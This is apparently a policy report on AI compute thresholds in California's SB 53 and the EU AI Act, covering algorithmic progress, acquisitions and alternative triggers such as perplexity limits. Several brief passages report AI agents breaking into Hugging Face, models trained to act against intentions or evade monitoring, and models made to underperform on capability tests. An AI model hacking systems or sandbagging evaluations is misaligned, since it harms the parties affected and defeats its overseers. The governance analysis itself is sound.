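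There may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. If so, the models below the threshold include several earlier versions of Opus, which were among the best available when they came out.

Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, so the disclosure meant cutting that estimate by at least two-thirds. Part of the error may come from the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second if they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. An outsider who knows how many chips a lab used, and for how long, but guesses the wrong precision will therefore miscount the operations by a factor of two. California counts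 all operations equally, regardless of precision.

The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN cites, so it should be close to California's count. The EU's count could be higher because it adds synthetic data.

The disclosure covers only released models. Anthropic's charts also show a stronger model from November that the company was using internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. California applies some duties to models that a lab has never released, so it matters there whether this model used more than 10^26 operations in training.

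### Which duties a model below 10^26 would miss

SB 53 places some duties on companies and others on individual models. A lab is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the compute threshold. If Fable or Mythos is above it, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, but that doesn't make its other models frontier models.

| Duty | Lab has another model above 10^26 | Lab has no model above 10^26 |
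|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers) | Applies to the company | Doesn't apply |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing the model | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Assess catastrophic risks from using the model internally, and send the state summaries (large developers) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Report critical safety incidents involving the model | Mostly doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
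| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Applies to the company | Doesn't apply |

The clearest loss is the transparency report, which all frontier developers must publish when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. An Opus model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations wouldn't need one, however well it performed.

The company's framework would fill only part of the gap. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes it as a company-wide account of how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and controls its own use of frontier models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, risks count as catastrophic if they would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The statute defines these risks in terms of frontier models,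 so a lab could follow its framework faithfully for Fable and leave out a smaller Opus model.

Anthropic publishes a long safety report with each major model, so its disclosure doesn't mean that these models went untested. But the report is voluntary for a model below the threshold, and a lab under commercial pressure could shorten it or stop publishing it without breaking this law.

The gap also undermines the law's main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that later laws can draw on. If most of a leading lab's new models fall below the threshold, the state will learn the least about the models that reach frontier capability with the least training compute, which are also the easiest for others to reproduce.

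California's SB 53 has a compute threshold, but it also requires reports only of certain serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A lower compute threshold would therefore not necessarily have changed that answer.

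The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations still covers many more models, since it is a tenth of California's. If the Opus 4 models used a quarter of Nesov's original estimate, they took about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. A much smaller model, such as one from Anthropic's Haiku line, might fall below it, but the Commission could still designate that model if it had enough users or raised other concerns.

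### How quickly the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress means that a lab can reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g a year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely cited estimate of about six for g. The paper used 1,324 test results from 179 models to place the models on one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compared the trend in capability with the compute developers had used. According to Epoch AI's summary, a statistical analysis separated the gains from extra compute from the gains from better software, which gave the sixfold figure.

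Patel and Han's experiments with public data and model recipes imply a much slower rate of about 1.9-fold a year, based on a 44-fold gain over six years. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an even slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, which matches what OpenAI found in 2020 for image-recognition models.

The table applies each rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

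| Annual gain | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |

After three years, the fastest and slowest rates give results that differ by a factor of about 45. At the sixfold rate, a capability that costs roughly $140 million in chip time today would then cost about $650,000, even if chip prices didn't fall. At the 1.9-fold rate, it would still cost about $20 million.

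At any of these rates, a capability that needs exactly 10^26 operations today, California's threshold, will need fewer next year, so a new model could match it without being a frontier model under the state's law. The rate mainly determines how soon the same thing happens at the EU's threshold, and how many developers can afford the capability by then.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts divide each year's progress between better methods and more compute, since labs improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time.

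The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the growth in pretraining compute at four to five times a year. Growth of 4.5 times is about 0.65 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A rough estimate of how much compute contributed to the rise also requires the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds when methods stay the same, and the result is sensitive to that missing number.

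- If it adds 10 points, extra compute explains 6.5 of the 14 points. Better methods explain the other 7.5, and getting those from compute alone would have taken 5.6 times as much (10^0.75).
- If it adds 15 points, extra compute explains 9.8 points. The remaining 4.2 are worth a 1.9-fold increase (10^0.28).

A moderate change in one uncertain number therefore lowers the estimate from nearly sixfold to 1.9-fold. The 10 and 15 are only illustrations. The published studies use more careful methods, but their estimates have the same problem.

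Errors in the compute figures can also hide algorithmic progress. Most labs keep these figures secret, so researchers use outside estimates. If they assume a model took 3 × 10^26 operations when it took 7.5 × 10^25, they miss a fourfold gain in efficiency. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that estimates for its models have been too high. If the error has grown over time, algorithmic progress has been faster than those estimates imply.

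Studies also measure different kinds of progress. Ho and colleagues' capability scores reflect everything a lab does to a model, including reinforcement learning, while Patel and Han looked only at pretraining. Training a model to check its own work could therefore raise Ho and colleagues' estimate a great deal without affecting Patel and Han's.

The measured fall in required compute also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a wasteful developer uses 4 × 10^26 operations to reach a capability that a careful one could have reached with 10^26. A year later, a careful developer matches it with 5 × 10^25. The required compute appears to have fallen eightfold, but methods improved only twofold, and the remaining factor of four comes from the first developer's waste.

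Finally, some improvements help mainly large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who tested it on small models would conclude that it hardly mattered.

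Patel and Han trained only small models, so their method could miss most of a gain like this. The sixfold estimate, by contrast, can overstate savings when analysts apply it over several years. Cutting training compute from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23 means training at less than a two-hundredth of the scale, where some of the methods behind the sixfold rate would save less. The requirement after three years is therefore probably higher than 4.6 × 10^23, but 1.5 × 10^25 may be too high because it leaves out progress after pretraining.

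### What a count of operations leaves out

Lawmakers could account for better pretraining by lowering the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI argues that this probably won't be enough, because labs now also improve models in ways that a simple total of training compute doesn't capture.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability partly because some operations add far more capability than others. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain it. With this training and more time to reason, the model's score rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

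OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows a similar jump. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3, but 机器之心 reports that it scored only 137.

California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it gives each operation the same weight. A model with 5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and a tenth as many of reinforcement learning has a total of 5.5 × 10^25, just over half the threshold, even if the reinforcement learning turned it from an average model into one of the best.

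This mismatch could shrink if reinforcement learning comes to make up most of the total. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't have lasted long, because it would mean at least a 250-fold increase in a year. Anthropic's totals, including reinforcement learning, stayed mostly below 10^26.

A model's training compute may also leave out compute spent on other models, such as the stronger "teacher" model that a distilled model learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed only about 3% of the compute. If a lab spent 3 × 10^26 operations on a teacher and 2 × 10^25 on the distilled model, SB 53 would cover the teacher but probably not the distilled model, because the law's definition doesn't mention compute spent on a separate model.

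The usual counts of training compute also leave out the work of building reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A lab may have to generate and assess millions of answers to build a good reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Epoch AI's last objection is that a model's abilities depend on how people use it. The same model can do much more with a web browser, a way to run code and more time to reason. Claude Code, for instance, makes Claude far more useful for programming without changing its training. A threshold based on training compute treats the model the same with or without these additions.

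### The case for keeping a threshold

The case for compute thresholds doesn't depend on compute predicting capability exactly. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, suggests using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then testing what those models can do. Missing a dangerous model at the first step is worse than creating unnecessary paperwork for a harmless one, so the threshold should be set low. Regulators also need to be able to add models that fall below it, as the European Commission can.

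The largest models probably still exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model with an unusually large jump in capability, provides some support for this. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a larger training run as another likely cause. If so, a compute threshold would have caught the model that most needed attention, even if it missed later models that used less compute.

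Nesov argues that the need for compute would still limit how far the danger spreads. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient, a rival that knew those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it. Monitoring large clusters of chips would therefore still reveal most attempts. This argument weakens as training becomes more efficient, however, and backslashN fears that unmonitored developers may already have enough compute to be dangerous.

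In the spring of 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, made a more basic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argued that compute is a cost, so AI developers want to use less of it for the same result even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. US banking law places stricter rules on larger banks, and some may stay small to avoid them, but most companies want to grow.

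Ball thought both ways of running such a law were bad. Lawmakers could keep raising the threshold as training runs grew, but then the law would apply only to the largest companies while smaller ones caught up below the threshold. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and end up regulating much of the industry as computing got cheaper.

Anthropic's disclosure supports Ball's account of the incentives, because even one of the world's best-funded labs reached the frontier with less compute than outsiders expected. But the prediction about a fixed threshold looks weaker, because many leading models are still below 10^26 operations more than two years later. California also limits its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small developer that crossed the threshold would face only the lighter ones. Ball's confidence that the largest companies already took safety seriously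 is harder to share after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Lawmakers' third option is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. Many startups could afford a run of that size, which costs about $14 million under the same assumptions as before, but the revenue test would exempt them. The lower threshold would cover most of the Claude models that now fall below California's, and it would match the EU's.

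Lowering the threshold once would work only temporarily. A tenfold cut would offset 15 months of progress if the rate is sixfold a year, or more than three and a half years if it is 1.9-fold. The lower threshold would also cover some models that are no longer impressive, because an inefficient model can use 10^25 operations and still be far behind the best. Limiting the duties to new releases from large companies would keep that burden modest.

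In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training and after release.

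The first official review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The law requires the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute over capability tests, which developers can complete only after training. But the definition must also cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer covers all of them.

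## How acquisitions affect rules based on compute thresholds

California's threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes some frontier models. Acquisitions can leave more or fewer frontier models uncovered, depending on whether the buyer takes a startup's staff, its model or the whole company.

### Hiring people who know how to train with less compute

A lab that hires a startup's researchers may get a better model from the same amount of training compute, so the improvement doesn't push the model over a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the company responsible for a model (its provider) must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research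 that leads to more efficient training.

Suppose a startup uses 5 × 10^24 operations on experiments and learns how to train models twice as efficiently. A larger lab hires the team and trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The lab has to count only those 8 × 10^24 operations, which puts the model below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the model is as good as one that would once have needed 1.6 × 10^25, and the two companies together used 1.3 × 10^25, both of which are above the threshold.

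The result depends on what the lab takes from the startup.

| What the lab takes | Compute the EU adds to the new model's total |
|---|---|
| Researchers, or a licence to their methods | None |
| A model's parameters, as the starting point for more training | All the compute that went into training that model |
| Unpublished synthetic data | The compute used to write it, including any text the startup discarded |
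| A stronger model to act as the teacher in distillation | None for training the teacher |
| A reward model | None for training it |

The exclusion is reasonable, because nobody can convert a researcher's knowledge into a number of operations, and one experiment may influence many later models at several companies. But it means a regulator's count can leave out what a reverse acquihire contributes. Mustafa Suleyman, who came to Microsoft from Inflection, told staff that Microsoft's latest base model had needed a quarter of the compute of OpenAI's equivalent. If Inflection's former staff were responsible for part of that reduction, their contribution would only lower the count.

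Labs would learn to train models with less compute even without acquisitions, since they also hire people individually, read published research and find more efficient methods themselves. An acquisition just brings in a whole team's knowledge at once.

### When a purchase turns a small developer into a large one

Latham & Watkins notes that most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. The $500 million revenue test for that group includes affiliates' revenue. The law defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly.

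Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but it doesn't need a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys it, the startup becomes a large frontier developer without training anything new. Lawyers could argue whether this happens on the day of the purchase or the following January, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

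Acquisitions cause this effect because a small developer gains a rich affiliate only when someone takes control of it. But none of the startups in the twenty deals is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. SpaceX's takeover of xAI is a closer example. Sacra estimates Grok's revenue at about $500 million, almost exactly California's revenue threshold, and SpaceX's other businesses put the group far above it.

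Acquisitions would matter less if California's revenue threshold were lower. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. At $100 million, more startups would have been subject to the stricter duties before they were acquired.

Reverse acquihires generally avoid the revenue test because the buyer doesn't control the startup. The startup therefore isn't the buyer's affiliate, and the buyer's revenue doesn't count. A structure that keeps a deal out of merger review can also keep the startup out of California's stricter category.

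The EU applies the same duties to providers of every size, but an acquisition may raise the maximum fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with a turnover of €40 million, 3% is €1.2 million, so the limit is €15 million. If a group with a turnover of €100 billion buys the startup, and the Commission counts the whole group's turnover as it does in competition cases, the limit rises to €3 billion.

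### Building on another company's model

A company can also get a powerful model by further training one that someone else built. Cursor did this with Composer 2, a coding model it released in March 2026. TechCrunch reported that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that the company had started from an open model, but said that only about a quarter of the compute used to make the final model went into that base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

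Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, nine times the amount needed to trigger the rule. Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, unless the model's abilities were too narrow for it to count as general-purpose.

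Composer 2 may also be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2.5 (32 billion active parameters per token and about 30 trillion training tokens) imply roughly 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total was about 2.3 × 10^25. The EU counts the compute behind inherited parameters, so Cursor would have turned a model below the threshold into one above it. The estimate is rough because Robinson's figure of a quarter was approximate and the calculation leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning. California's threshold is more than four times this estimate.

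The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third rule as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. A company that reaches it has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the company must also assess and reduce the risks.

A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute may be too high for reinforcement learning. If another company had turned GPT-4o into o1, it would probably have used far less compute than that, despite the large gain in capability. The Commission could still treat that company as the provider, because the threshold is only a guide to whether a model has changed significantly.

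Cursor built on Kimi before SpaceX bought it, so acquisitions don't create this problem and may reduce it. The one-third rule applies only to a company separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. When Cursor was independent, it could have fine-tuned Grok with a tenth of Grok's training compute and normally would not have become the provider. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, the same work would probably count as SpaceX's further development of its own model. SpaceX would then have to cover it in the risk assessment that providers of such models must keep up to date.

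### Models whose makers have left

After a reverse acquihire, the startup keeps the legal duties for its model even though the people who understand the model now work for the buyer. The AI Act assigns those duties to the model's provider, which it defines as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, so hiring the model's developers doesn't make the buyer its provider.

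Inflection illustrates the risk. In 2023 it announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 operations, at the EU's threshold. The Microsoft deal followed in March 2024. If Inflection still offered EU customers a model slightly above the threshold, it would have until August 2, 2027 to comply, the deadline for models released before August 2025. It would have to assess the model's risks for as long as the model stayed in use, without most of the people who built it. Microsoft would have no duties for that model unless it became a provider itself, for instance by heavily modifying it and releasing the result.

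The remaining staff might not know what data their former colleagues used. The European Commission doesn't require providers to retrain models released before August 2025 when information about the training data is unavailable, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

A deal can count as a takeover under competition law but not under the AI Act. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection would remain responsible for its models under the AI Act.

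An acquisition could release a frontier developer from some of its duties in California. Suppose the developer earns $700 million in one year, loses its leaders to a buyer and earns $300 million the next. From the following January it no longer counts as a large developer, so it can stop maintaining its framework for catastrophic risks while still selling the same model.

A lab can lose its researchers without a deal, as Thinking Machines did when several founding members left for Meta. But reverse acquihires make this problem more likely, because they remove a startup's leaders together and leave the company in place. Lawmakers could require the buyer to make former staff available until the startup withdraws the model or trains replacements. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires this.

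### Fewer developers to supervise

Acquisitions could make a regulator's job easier by leaving fewer developers to watch. A team working at the pace of METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic could examine fewer than five labs a year, and would need more than seven years to cover the 36 model developers that Cen and colleagues started their database with. Hiring more teams would take time. The European Commission wrote in 2025 that the field of outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent.

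A merger can also make it clearer which company regulators should ask about a model. SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together before their merger closed. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, but it decides case by case. SpaceX now owns Cursor, so it controls both companies' records.

The deals so far have brought little of this benefit. Most companies bought since 2025 didn't train frontier models, so buying them barely changed the number of developers that need close supervision. Reverse acquihires leave the startup in existence, but it may no longer be able to answer a regulator's technical questions.

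When there are fewer labs, a regulator also depends more on each one for information. If it supervised three labs instead of twenty similar ones, it would have far fewer answers to compare. Anthropic withheld parts of METR's assessment even from a committee of the British Parliament.

### Four alternatives to a compute threshold

Lawmakers could replace a compute threshold, or add to it, with rules that have other triggers.

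| Rule | What triggers it | How a lab could evade it | What a merger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based regulation | A company's revenue or research spending | Splitting the company, or paying outsiders to do research | The two companies' figures are added together |
| Capability tests | A model's results | Making the model do worse on the tests | Nothing, because the model is the same |
| Limits on pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text | Worsening the loss on purpose, or improving the model after pretraining | The new owner may not have agreed to the limit |
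| Disclosure of compute use | Membership of an agreement, or a legal duty to report | Using outside chips, or mislabelling research | The percentages can change even if the research doesn't |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law should apply to a company because of features such as its spending on AI research, not because one of its models was trained with a certain amount of compute. Such a law could cover the company's security and internal use of AI as well as the models it releases.

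This approach partly accounts for hired expertise, because research spending includes researchers' pay. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year. A lab that spends $900 million and then hires a team for $150 million a year would cross it, even if its training compute stayed the same. If two labs that each spend $600 million merged, the combined lab would also cross it.

A threshold based on research spending could miss research that a lab acquires by buying a startup. If a lab spends $700 million on its own research and $500 million on a startup, accountants may record much of the startup's price as an asset, not as research spending. The lab would then stay below a $1 billion threshold unless the law also counted acquisitions. An efficient small developer could also reach the frontier without spending that much.

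Capability tests would cover such a developer, and they would reflect better methods wherever the lab got them. EU law already uses capability as its standard. A model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that they do. The European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve, and it can add benchmarks to the legal test.

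*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may show that one model is better than another but not by how much. That matters less for the EU's standard, which depends only on whether a model is at least as good as the leading ones, than for a rule based on how fast capability is growing. A more practical problem is that developers could submit a weaker version for testing than the one they use, the reverse of what Meta did with Llama 4.

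### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is available before the later stages of training. For each token, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of:

−ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of ¼, its loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, which here is 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to ⅓, the loss falls to about 1.10 and the perplexity to 3.

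In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that AI's abilities come mostly from training in prediction. He proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

A limit based on a model's loss would reflect some of the expertise that a compute threshold misses. If newly hired researchers make pretraining more efficient, loss can fall while compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

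The right limit would be hard to choose. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A lab would reach a limit set 0.05 below its best model's loss in less than four months at the recent pace, but would need more than two years at the earlier one.

Labs also cut text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. A loss of 1.2 per token with four characters in each token is equivalent to a loss of 1.5 with five, because both are 0.3 per character. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think an independent body could solve much of this problem by testing every lab's models on one shared set of text.

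Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's proposal but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A loss limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

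Kaplan also warned that labs could worsen a model's loss with little effort and without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that real text contains. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary changes in training.

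Kaplan is also concerned that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track each finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

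Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for closed models, a limit on loss would slow progress by roughly half at most, from 14 points a year on Epoch's index to about 7. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over, since labs under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

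Acquisitions could weaken a loss limit in another way. Lorica notes that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods might leak or be stolen. A rival could also get them by hiring the people who know them. A lab that had not accepted the limit would have a strong reason to acquire such a team, because it could use the methods immediately. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a start, but would prefer one that also restricts research into better algorithms.

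### Reporting how labs use their chips

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs report how they use all their computing. A lab would record the chip time and purpose of every job, convert time on different chips to a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. This would reveal the experiments that a count of one model's training compute leaves out.

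In one example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, 2% for customer work that later feeds into training, and 19% for other customer work. The remaining 15% goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. Under an agreement to slow down, the combined share that improves capabilities might fall from 66% to 20%, and the share serving customers might rise to 51%.

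Dean and Larsen worry most about labs that use chips outside the reporting system or label capabilities research as something else. To discourage mislabelling, each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the lab had classed as not improving capabilities, with projects that used more computing proportionally more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that computing were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing all of it, though someone would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

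One proposal is to start with the framework that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, then move to a channel with stronger penalties for false reports. The first step would keep the existing law's weakness, because a lab that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations wouldn't have to publish a framework.

A full acquisition would add the startup's chips to the buyer's reports, which would help if the buyer had been using the startup to do research outside the reporting system. A reverse acquihire would give the buyer the results of the startup's past experiments, but the buyer's reports would not include the chip time used to run them.

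Purchases can also make the percentages misleading. Suppose a lab uses 64% of its 300,000 chips, or 192,000, for capabilities research. It then buys an application company whose 150,000 chips all serve customers. The share used for capabilities research falls to 43%, although the lab is doing as much of it as before. An agreement to slow research would therefore have to limit the number of chips as well as the percentage.
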